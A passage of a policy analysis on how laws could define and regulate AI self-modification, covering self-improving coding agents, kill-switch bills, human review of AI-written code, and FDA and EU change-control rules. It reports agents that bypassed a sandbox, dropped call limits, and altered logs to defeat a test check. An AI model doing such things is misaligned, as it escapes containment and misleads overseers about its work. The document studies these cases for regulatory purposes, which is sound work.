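| Polyglot | o3-mini (scored the run) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The gains on SWE-bench carried over to other models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained more than the model used in the run, but the gains on Polyglot almost disappeared. *Darwin Gödel Machine* interprets both results as evidence that the improvements are general, which seems too generous given that the Polyglot gain was about one percentage point. The results better support the conclusion that the effect of a scaffolding change depends heavily on the model and the task, so nobody can judge it from the code alone.

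In a control run, the original agent, rather than its improved versions, made every change. The best result was 39 per cent on SWE-bench, so almost two-thirds of the 30-point gain did not depend on improved agents rewriting themselves. A definition of self-modification that required a changed agent to make the next change would exclude this run, despite its gains.

Only 51.3 per cent of the agents generated in the SWE-bench run could still edit code. In another control run, which kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive, the score reached just 23 per cent. The best agent performed about as well as human-designed open systems but worse than the best commercial ones.

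### Successors in 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the hand-written procedure for choosing where an agent should improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put that procedure inside the program that the agent can edit. Their "hyperagent" has one part that does tasks and another that modifies agents, and it can rewrite both. The underlying models stay fixed.

On the full Polyglot test, the hyperagents' score rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, a gain similar to that of the older system. The new method mattered more outside programming. On predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, the score rose from zero to 71 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for an existing AI reviewer. The zero is misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. On designing rewards for a simulated robot, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. After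 people adapted the older system by hand, it scored 59 per cent and 0.348 on these two tasks, and the differences between its scores and the hyperagents' were not statistically significant.

Some hyperagents gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. When the researchers moved such agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems, the agents produced better task-solving agents than the original could. Zhang and colleagues say this does not establish self-accelerating improvement. In the main experiments, the hyperagents could not edit the tests or the rule for choosing which agents to modify next, so people still decided what counted as better.

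Other projects focus on choosing better changes. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) tries to improve the diagnosis behind each change without running more tests. It also notes that people still engineered most of the scaffolding in well-known coding agents such as SWE-agent. The systems described here are research projects, so their results don't show how often commercial agents rewrite their own loops.

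### What a fixed model guarantees

A supporter of exclusion could accept these results and reply that a fixed model limits how far any agent can go. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues examine this argument with some simple mathematics. Suppose that the quality of an agent's work has a score between 0 and 1, that it starts at V₀, and that the best score the agent can reach is B. The gains from successive rounds, η₁, η₂ and so on, must then satisfy

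η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ B − V₀

If an agent starts at 0.2 and its upper bound B is 0.5, its future gains can total at most 0.3, so they must shrink towards zero. This is reassuring only while B stays fixed. The paper's hypothesis is that new scaffolding can raise B without any change to the weights, up to some final limit that the weights set. Nobody knows how to measure that limit, and it might be far above what the agent could do when a regulator tested it.

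The hypothesis is plausible but untested. The paper proposes an experiment, which nobody has run, that would keep the model fixed, add abilities to the scaffolding one at a time, and count how many tasks the agent can solve at least once in many attempts. The Darwin Gödel Machine's scores are consistent with the hypothesis but don't prove it. Its agents learned to make several attempts and pick the best, so the new scaffolding may have found some solutions that the old one would also have found with more tries.

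For a regulator, though, the practical problem exists either way. According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already test models with strong scaffolding under their safety frameworks, but mostly schedule new tests around training events. An agent could go from 20 to 50 per cent between two such events without a new test being due. A statute that covered only weights would leave the same gap. Zelikman and colleagues warned in 2023 that people may misjudge what a model can do if they do not test it with strong scaffolding.

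### Safety controls in scaffolding

Besides the parts that make an agent more capable, scaffolding includes the permissions that determine which files and accounts the agent may use, the logs that record its actions, the programs that monitor those logs, and the functions that stop it. If the definition excluded all scaffolding, an agent that changed any of these would not legally have modified itself.

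Experimental agents have made such changes. Zelikman and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 10,000 independent improvements to the STOP program, which contained a setting that kept generated code inside a sandbox. A simple text check found that 0.42 per cent of the results apparently ran code outside the sandbox, compared with 0.12 per cent for GPT-3.5. The rates were slightly higher with an explicit warning, though the difference could be due to chance. Where the output included a reason for bypassing the sandbox, it was usually efficiency.

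The same experiments show how this can happen without bad intent. Early versions of STOP included written limits on how many times a program could call the model. New versions often left out the limits for "simplification". Programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the system selected them.

A clearer case comes from a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which researchers tried to stop agents from claiming to have run tests when they had not. They scored each agent with a check that relied on certain records in its logs, and told the agents not to change those records. One agent got a perfect score without solving the problem, by changing its logging so that the check no longer worked. The researchers found that agents got around the check more often when they could see its code.

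These cases all occurred in controlled research, and the rates in STOP were low. But a low rate is less reassuring when an agent makes thousands of changes, and selection can preserve the rare one that removes a limit. People found these cases by examining the code, which supports the claim that scaffolding is readable, but under a blanket exclusion no rule on self-modification would require anyone to read it.

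### The AI Kill Switch Act

Khanna's proposed ban would cover models that change their own containment or shutdown controls. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9917, would instead make companies responsible for keeping such controls working. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

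Lieu's draft of 13 July would have the Department of Homeland Security make rules requiring a covered company to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. Under the draft, an AI system includes software that "operates autonomously" by using AI, so it would include an agent's scaffolding.

This duty depends on the result, not on who caused it. If an agent tidies its own loop code and the stop command no longer works, the company has lost an ability that the law requires it to maintain, whether or not anyone would call the change self-modification. The draft would excuse a minor violation or a technical defect if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it.

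The draft gives permissions, monitoring and logs weaker protection, through a duty to report "covered incidents" within 15 days. These include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system's concealment of its actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The draft's examples include a system that alters "operational rules or safety restrictions" without authorisation from the developer or operator, and one that subverts a monitoring mechanism.

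Hawley and Blumenthal's bill uses nearly the same words about altering rules, but Lieu's draft specifies who can give the authorisation. The reference to an unintended goal creates a new difficulty, however, because an agent that widens its own permissions to finish its assigned job is pursuing the intended goal by a forbidden route. A company could argue that this was not a loss of control and that it had nothing to report.

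The bill would also cover few companies. According to Broadband Breakfast, it applies to systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and to operators that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A covered incident must happen outside structured testing, so the bill might not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal evaluation with an unreleased model. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

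The bill would not regulate scaffolding that makes an agent more capable but leaves its controls intact. That may be the right choice for a bill about shutdown, but legislators writing a law on self-modification have to decide whether to regulate such scaffolding too.

### Excluding temporary code

A legislature could exclude code that an agent discards when its task ends. This would suit the script that counts late invoices and remove a large share of the pointless reports. Operators could qualify almost automatically by giving each task a fresh workspace and deleting it afterwards.

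The exclusion fails when a temporary change does lasting harm. For example, an agent might give itself access to a customer database for twenty minutes, permanently delete some records by mistake and then restore the old permissions. Drafters would also need to define when a task ends, which is as hard as defining a session for fast weights. Exempting code only if nothing loads it after the task would help, because the law would then at least cover a throwaway script that becomes a tool.

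### Excluding code that leaves safety controls alone

Alternatively, a law could cover changes to permissions, logging, monitoring and shutdown, and exclude all other scaffolding. An agent could then save a skill for preparing monthly reports without paperwork, but an agent that gave itself access to the payroll folder would be covered. Engineers can usually see such changes in a file's history, so this exclusion suits a rule with serious penalties.

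A rule that covers scaffolding changes only when they affect safety controls would not cover the Darwin Gödel Machine's main result. The agent improved from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench mostly by giving itself a better editor and a better way of working, neither of which is a safety control. A legislature worried about recursive self-improvement would therefore have exempted the best-documented example of an agent improving its own code.

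It can also be hard to tell which scaffolding edits matter. In the side experiment with the logs, the agent changed the record format, and a reviewer could easily have mistaken the edit for routine tidying. It mattered only because a check elsewhere relied on the old format. A statute could require developers to keep a list of the files their controls depend on, and cover any change to a listed file. Developers would then have a reason to keep the list short, so an auditor would have to check it.

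### Excluding changes with no measured capability gain

A rule could instead exclude scaffolding changes that do not make the agent measurably more capable. It would rightly exclude the note about metric units and the changes by which many agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's run broke their own ability to edit code. It would still cover the improved editor.

The exclusion would wrongly exempt changes to safety controls that don't improve test performance, such as an agent switching off part of its own logging. An exception for safety controls would fix this, but the measurement itself has other problems.

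- A change can matter without an immediate gain. The ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench include two, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored worse than their parents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a related system, judges an agent's potential by the performance of its descendants for much the same reason.
- The gain depends on the model. The scaffolding from the Polyglot run added more than 16 points with o3-mini and about one point with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A company that upgraded its model could turn an exempt change into a covered one, or the reverse, without touching the scaffolding.
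- Testing can be expensive. In 2025, running a single agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is affordable for a new version of a product but absurd for every saved note.

The word "measured" also gives companies an incentive not to measure. Even with an agreed capability test, the law would have to specify who must run it and when.

### Covering scaffolding only inside frontier developers

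The last option is to cover scaffolding only at companies that train frontier models. A leading laboratory would have to report that its research agents rewrote their own tools, but an accountancy firm whose assistant saves a new skill every week would have nothing to report. The regulator would deal with a small number of large companies that can afford to keep records. This option also fits the concern about successor models, because these are the companies where better agents could speed up the development of the next model.

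However, much of the relevant work happens elsewhere. Researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI built the Darwin Gödel Machine using other companies' models. They more than tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench without access to its weights. An outside group could repeat this with a current model for the price of a used car, and the law would not apply to it. Nor would the law apply to a hospital or bank whose agent loosens its own permissions, even though the harm there could be immediate.

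The limit also does little to reduce reports from the companies that remain covered, because engineers at a frontier developer use agents for routine work all day, and those agents save notes and scripts just as other agents do.

### Combining the exclusions

These options work better together, because changes to safety controls and changes that add capability call for different treatment. An unauthorised change to a permission or a shutdown function can cause harm within minutes at any company. It should probably count even if it lasts only briefly and doesn't make the agent more capable. Such changes should be rare, so counting them would not overwhelm a regulator.

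Changes that make an agent more capable are more common and usually less urgent. A reporting rule could cover only changes that last beyond a task, and only at frontier developers, which could report periodic totals. A large rise could prompt a new assessment of the system, as a training run does now. The rule would still miss outside groups, but the burden of extending it to every company that improves an agent's tools would currently far outweigh the benefit.

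The law could also reduce the problem by requiring operators to keep safety controls where the agent cannot write to them. *Darwin Gödel Machine* similarly suggests an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate and halt the rest. Operators could then let agents rewrite their remaining scaffolding fairly freely. The requirement would also have to cover the records that a control relies on. In the side experiment, the agents could not see the check's code, but they could still edit the logs it read.

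## Human approval and responsibility for a change

Besides defining which weights, code and scaffolding it covers, a law has to specify when a change to them counts as made by the AI system itself. People take part in almost every change, if only by starting the system, so terms such as "autonomously" or "without human approval" mean little unless the law specifies what kind of human involvement it requires.

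### What "autonomously" can mean

Suppose a software company has an AI agent that maintains its internal programs, including the agent's own loop code. An engineer asks the agent to leave fewer jobs unfinished and gives it a budget of $500 a week. The agent normally asks a person for help after three failed attempts, so it changes one line of code to ask only after thirty. The change passes the automatic tests. Anyone on the team can stop it during the hour before it goes live, but nobody is looking. Every Friday the team reads one in twenty of the agent's changes, and this one isn't among them.

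The agent wrote the line, and the line alters the agent's later behaviour. If the law exempts changes with enough human involvement, whether this change is exempt depends on which kind of involvement the law accepts.

| Human involvement that the law accepts | In the example | Self-modification? |
|---|---|---|
| A person starts the process | The engineer gave the agent the job | No |
| A person approves each change | Nobody approved this line | Yes |
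| A person reviews a sample of changes | The team read other changes, after they went live | Unclear |
| A person sets a goal and a budget | The engineer did both | No, if the line serves the goal |
| A person could intervene | The team had an hour | No |

If starting the process were enough to count as human approval, a ban would cover almost nothing. A laboratory whose models did all the research would be exempt because somebody had once launched them. A goal and a budget restrict the agent more, but how much depends on how specific the goal is. Making thirty attempts serves the goal of finishing more jobs, but the engineer may not have expected the agent to stop asking for help. The budget limits only what the agent spends, not which lines it may change.

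The chance to intervene is weak evidence of control. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill that the advocacy group wrote for US states, lists what a court should look for: enough information for operators to notice a risk, time to act before the AI model does something irreversible, real authority to override it, and controls that are practicable under realistic conditions. An hour's delay would probably fail this test if the change went in at night.

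The bill also allows different kinds of control for different systems. It mentions approval of each action for models that work interactively with a person, and live monitoring for models that a person supervises. For a model that works alone within a bounded field, it mentions limits set during design, monitoring, and a way to halt the model.

Instead of using the word "autonomously", a drafter could write, for example, "a change that no authorised person examined and accepted before it took effect". The agent's new line would then count as self-modification, whoever had started the process.

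### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Autonomy can also be a matter of degree. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development its Claude models do. For the index, Epoch AI listed more than sixty research tasks and rated each from 0 to 5. It calls the list its best first attempt and has asked readers to point out errors.

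According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI has no part in the work at level AL0. At AL3 it collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", which means it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it with no human involvement.

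Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. In August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5. "Leads" is a strong word for AL4, since a person still sets the task and supervises the work.

By Anthropic's figures, a ban on research "without human involvement" would cover none of the company's work, a ban on research that AI "leads" would cover about a quarter, and a ban on research in which AI does a large part would cover nearly all of it.

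A reporting rule could use the scale as a common format for the estimates of work "without human review" that H.R. 10180 would let NIST request. But the scale has several weaknesses as a legal test.

The line between "close human direction" and supervision after a "high-level prompt" is vague, so two raters could easily place the same project on different sides. The percentage also depends on what the company counts as a task. If an engineer splits one large job into ten small ones, the percentage can change while the work stays the same.

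The ratings also come from inside the company, since Anthropic's own models made them using work records such as Slack messages. If a developer switched to a different rating model between two reports, that alone might change the score. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries a risk. It plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like these.

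An outside assessment in November 2026 showed how hard that can be. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published version. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers.

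In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a model had crossed such a threshold if experts with that much access can only call it plausible.

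A threshold at AL4, where AI "leads", might also miss much of what is speeding up development. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, much of the acceleration came from people using models as research assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

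Computing power is easier to check. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An inspector can count chips but can't tell from the count whether a person or a model decided what to run on them. The Index is useful for a reporting rule that also sets a fixed list of tasks and lets outsiders rate a sample, but it is too imprecise to use in deciding who pays a fine.

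### How well people review AI's changes

A rule that requires a person to approve each change does little good if that person doesn't read the change. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June 2026 as Claude produced more code.

The most detailed evidence comes from a software company that isn't an AI developer. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is added to the codebase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

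The company neared its target in the tenth month. By then, its staff were labelling about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-written, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated review soon covered more changes than human review, and the remaining human reviewers more often approved changes without comment.

However, engineers later reversed or repaired changes at about the same rate as before, so the thinner review had not visibly let more faults through. This is more reassuring for ordinary software, where customers complain if a page stops working, than for self-modification. If a change leads an agent to make thirty attempts before asking for help, the agent may seem to be working better than before, and nobody would think of reversing the change.

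*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI research code from 224 organisations, which is closer to the subject of these laws. It counts a change as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it. About 80 per cent of changes with no traceable use of AI were reviewed, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with traceable use. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

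Among people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30 per cent. The group's rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so agents probably don't explain all of the shortfall.

Other studies of open-source projects give mixed evidence on how much people review AI-written code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) finds no recorded review for 61 per cent of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests, and agents wrote most of the comments on the rest. But maintainers can read a change without leaving a record. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. People may therefore check fewer AI-written changes but spend longer on those they do check. The same paper cites evidence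 that people often steer the agent instead of reviewing its work independently, so a law would have to specify whether steering counts as approval.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations too readily. Psychologists have studied it in pilots, among others, and some of the code-review findings fit it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that AI-assisted changes were approved faster and with less scrutiny when they came from contributors who did not own the code than when they came from core members of the project. The pattern was reversed for changes made without AI. But fast approval doesn't prove bias, because a reviewer may have nothing to say about a good change.

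The reviewer may also rely on AI. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers used AI to understand a change or guide their review. If the model that wrote a change also explains it, an error in the change could reappear in the explanation. A statute could require the approver to see the change itself as well as any summary.

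Rules about review may help. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), open-source projects have adopted policies that allow AI assistance but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability. Projects with such policies have more disclosure and more extensive discussion during review, though this may be because careful projects are more likely to adopt them.

### A thousand changes a day

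Some arithmetic shows what individual approval would cost. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 changes a day and a person needs ten minutes to read each one:

1,000 × 10 minutes = 10,000 minutes ≈ 167 hours

To review 1,000 changes a day at about ten minutes each, a company would need 21 people working eight hours a day on nothing else. Five people would have only 2.4 minutes for each change.

Reading a sample takes much less time than reading every change. One person can read 50 randomly chosen changes in a little over eight hours. If one of the day's 1,000 changes is dangerous, the sample has a 5 per cent chance of including it. If the system makes the same kind of dangerous change 20 times, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 64 per cent. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find dangerous changes that the system makes repeatedly, but it is unlikely to stop a single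 one.

Mint reports that about 30,000 Anthropic agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system, which works afterwards, flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a person.

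People would need about 2.8 million hours to read a billion decisions at ten seconds each. Most of these decisions presumably have nothing to do with self-modification, but somebody or something has to pick out the ones that do. People designed the monitors and can intervene. If the law requires no more than that, Anthropic's agents work under human control, but they almost never do if it requires a person to approve each act.

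Requiring a person to approve each change is realistic only for changes that are both rare and serious, such as new weights for a frontier model or wider permissions for an agent. For other changes, a law could let a person approve a whole class together, provided that someone had set limits on the class and checked a sample. Regulators of some other products already work this way by approving plans in advance.

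### Changes that no person made

An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot owe a duty or pay a fine. Statutes usually address "persons", a term that includes companies. If a law covered only changes "by a person", it might not cover the agent that gave itself thirty attempts, because the engineer asked for fewer unfinished jobs but did not write the change or know about it. A court might treat the agent as the company's tool and the change as the company's act, but the law's wording would not require this.

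The Future of Life Institute's bill defines a "substantial alteration" as "a modification by a person other than the frontier AI developer". The modification must materially change the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way that the developer could not reasonably have foreseen. It must also be the proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to hold someone responsible. "Person" covers individuals, companies, governments and other legal entities. The bill declares that an AI model is not a legal person, so a change that a model makes to itself can never be a substantial alteration.

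The gap helps injured people in this bill because the term defines an exception to the developer's liability. The developer counts as the manufacturer unless it can prove that another person substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. If the model changed itself, no other person made the alteration, so the developer still counts as the manufacturer. The developer also cannot argue in its defense that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design, although the injured person still has to show that the model was defective.

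Suppose a hospital retrains a model in a way nobody could have foreseen, and the model then harms a patient. The hospital becomes the manufacturer of the altered model. If the model had made the same change to its own weights without anyone's involvement, the developer would have remained the manufacturer, even though the weights and the injury were identical. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to prevent models from changing themselves. After an accident, they would also have a reason to look for a person who had approved the change, perhaps a hospital employee who had accepted forty proposals in an hour.

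The bill makes it hard to shift the blame in this way. Substantial alterations exclude routine fine-tuning, prompt changes, and any modification that the developer should have known the release would enable. A company that sells an agent able to rewrite its own code would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the agent doing so.

The gap would do much more harm in a reporting rule. A duty to report every "substantial alteration", as the bill defines it, would apply if a contractor retrained the model, but not if the model retrained itself or the developer changed it.

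### Attributing the change to a company

The simplest fix is to write "by any person or AI system", or to leave out the actor, as SB 53 does in its clause on unauthorised changes to weights. Either wording is enough for a reporting rule, because the rule already requires the developer to report. A liability rule must also specify who is responsible for the change. One option is to write that "a change made by an AI system is an act of the person who operates it", or of the person who developed it.

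Responsibility should probably fall on whichever party, developer or operator, controlled the change. In the example of the thirty attempts, the company running the agent gave it write access to its own loop code and chose to let changes go live after an hour. That company could have prevented the change, whereas the developer of the underlying model may never have known that the agent existed. For changes to a hosted model's weights, the responsible party would usually be the developer, since only the developer can write to them. A statute could cover both cases by attributing a change to whoever could have withheld write access.

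The Future of Life Institute would instead make the companies jointly liable. A person injured by a defective model could recover the whole loss from any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause. The court would then divide the cost among them according to what each contributed, what each knew and how close each was to the harm. Contracts that make customers cover the developer's share would be void. The institute reasons that only developers have access to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is reasonably safe.

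This reasoning is weaker for openly released models. Under the bill, a developer that published its model's weights can count as a manufacturer of a model that someone else built from them, even though the developer can no longer monitor or stop any copy. That could discourage open releases, which was Howard's complaint about SB 1047. Holding whoever controls a model responsible would be easier on these developers, but an injured person might then have a claim only against a small operator that cannot pay.

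Attribution is also a poor basis for a serious crime. It can make the agent's edit count as the company's act, but most serious offences also require knowledge or intent, and nobody at the company knew about the edit. If the offence is writing to a frontier model's weights without permission, and the model did the writing, there is no obvious defendant. The legislature could instead punish a human decision, such as knowingly giving an agent write access to those weights without the safeguards the law requires.

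All of these rules depend on records of who did what. The Future of Life Institute's bill would require developers to keep logs of model behaviour, and records of who had authority to override or shut down a model, for at least six years. If the records were missing, a court could draw conclusions against the developer. Operators could have a similar duty to record who approved each change, what that person saw and how long they took to decide. A log showing 300 approvals in an hour, one every twelve seconds, would be good evidence that nobody had read the changes.

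## Rules for products that change after approval

Hospitals and factories already use products whose software keeps learning or receives updates after sale. If regulators required a new application for every update, manufacturers would delay useful repairs, but if they required nothing, the product in use might soon have little in common with the one they examined. Laws on medical devices, high-risk AI systems and machinery address this largely by treating a manufacturer's planned changes differently from unplanned ones. The FRONTIER Act, the US bill on frontier models, uses some of the same terms for a different purpose.

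### Change plans for medical devices

In the United States, a manufacturer must normally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Congress created an exception in December 2022. Under 21 U.S.C. § 360e–4, the manufacturer needs no new application for a change consistent with a "predetermined change control plan" that the FDA has already approved.

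The statute covers devices of every kind, but the FDA has written separate guidance for devices that use AI. It explained the plans at length in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The agency issued a new edition on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) keeps the same three parts:

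1. A description of each planned change and the reason for it.
2. A protocol for making the changes, which covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update to users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and in combination with the others.

The FDA illustrates this with a hypothetical monitor for intensive care. An AI model in the monitor tracks signals such as blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The plan limits how far the monitor's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it catches, may fall below that of the original device. If the retrained model gives significantly fewer false alarms and stays within that limit, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again.

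Small losses can add up if a manufacturer compares each new version only with the one before it. Suppose the original monitor catches 90 per cent of emergencies, the margin allows a drop of 2 percentage points, and each retraining lowers that rate by 1.5 points. Every retraining would pass a comparison with the previous version, and after five of them the monitor would catch 82.5 per cent. The second retraining would fail a comparison with the original, because the monitor would then catch 87 per cent. The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original and the version just before it.

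The statute has a similar safeguard for later products. Manufacturers bring many devices to the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that existed before those changes. Otherwise a series of planned changes could gradually lower the standard for a whole class of products.

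### What a plan can cover

The FDA names three kinds of change that may suit a plan: improving performance by retraining on new data of the same type, adding sources of input such as another make of scanner, and adapting the device to a particular group within the patients it already serves. Changes can differ between sites, so a plan could let the copies in two hospitals adapt to their own patients and gradually diverge.

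A plan can even allow changes that no person reviews one by one. According to *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript by the consultancy Innolitics, the FDA's guidance also covers "continuous learning", in which software updates the model automatically. The FDA admits that such devices are more complex to assess, and suggests that manufacturers set limits, or "guardrails", on the automatic updates.

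Changes under a plan must stay within the device's intended use and, with few exceptions, within the conditions and patients for which the FDA authorised it. The FDA also wants a plan to contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so "general improvements" would not be specific enough.

The manufacturer also cannot freely change the plan, because a change generally needs a new application. This requirement addresses the problem Koch's distinction raised, of a system that revises the norm it uses to judge its own revisions. A device may learn continuously under an FDA plan, but neither the device nor its manufacturer can freely relax the test that each update must pass.

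One real example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist ultrasound training take usable images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020, before the 2022 statute, and the agency's 2021 action plan for AI-based medical software highlighted it because the manufacturer had used a change control plan for future modifications. The method fits this device well because its purpose stays the same as the model improves, and heart specialists can judge whether the images are good enough.

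### Unplanned changes to a device

The FDA decides whether to approve the plan, but the manufacturer then decides whether each change fits it and records the reasons. If an update fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the protocol should require the manufacturer to record the failure and not implement the update. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction. The current edition of the FDA's guidance includes a flowchart to help manufacturers decide when they must apply again (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

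In a second version of the FDA's monitor example, the manufacturer retrains the model according to the protocol, and its false alarms and sensitivity stay the same. But the model unexpectedly gains the ability to predict that a patient will become unstable. To advertise this ability, as it wants to, the manufacturer needs a new application because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

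In this case the manufacturer noticed the ability and wanted to claim it. The example does not settle what would happen if a manufacturer kept quiet about a new ability or never looked for one. A self-modification law could not rely on the same incentive, since a developer would have little reason to advertise that its model had learned to get around a monitoring program.

### "Substantial modification" in the AI Act

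The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Before such a system goes on sale, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight.

Article 3 defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after the system has gone on sale or into use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or modify its intended purpose. Article 43 requires a new assessment after such a change, even if the system stays with its current customer.

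Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply. Article 15 requires providers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Without this safeguard, a hiring tool that learned from its own shortlists could reinforce its early mistakes.

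Suppose a provider plans for its hiring tool to retrain every month on recruiters' decisions, and sets a limit on how far the tool's error rates for men and women may differ. A retraining that stays within the limit is a planned change. If the difference exceeds the limit, the change is no longer planned, and the provider needs a new assessment if the change also affects compliance.

The definition does not specify who or what makes the change, so it can cover a change that a system makes to itself. But such a change would rarely meet the condition about purpose, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that its provider specifies in documents such as the instructions and advertising. A hiring tool that taught itself to estimate applicants' political views would still have the same intended purpose, so a regulator would have to show that the new behaviour affected the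 tool's compliance with the other requirements.

Under Article 25, a customer or other third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system legally becomes its provider. If the system modifies itself, no third party has modified it, so the original provider presumably stays responsible, as a developer would under the Future of Life Institute's model bill.

For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an independent body. The provider therefore also decides first whether its own change is substantial, though national authorities can challenge that decision later. The Act instructs the European Commission to write guidelines on what counts as substantial. These rules concern high-risk systems. For companies that modify a general-purpose model, the Commission has proposed a test based on computing power.

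The rule on learning systems does not apply yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until then, no decisions from authorities or courts will show how much detail a provider must give about changes it plans but cannot fully predict.

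### "Self-evolving behaviour" in machinery

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 comes closer to naming self-modification. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Annex I lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, as well as machinery with such systems built in. One example would be a camera system that learns to recognise workers and stops a robot arm when somebody comes too close. The manufacturer cannot certify such a system without an independent body taking part in the assessment.

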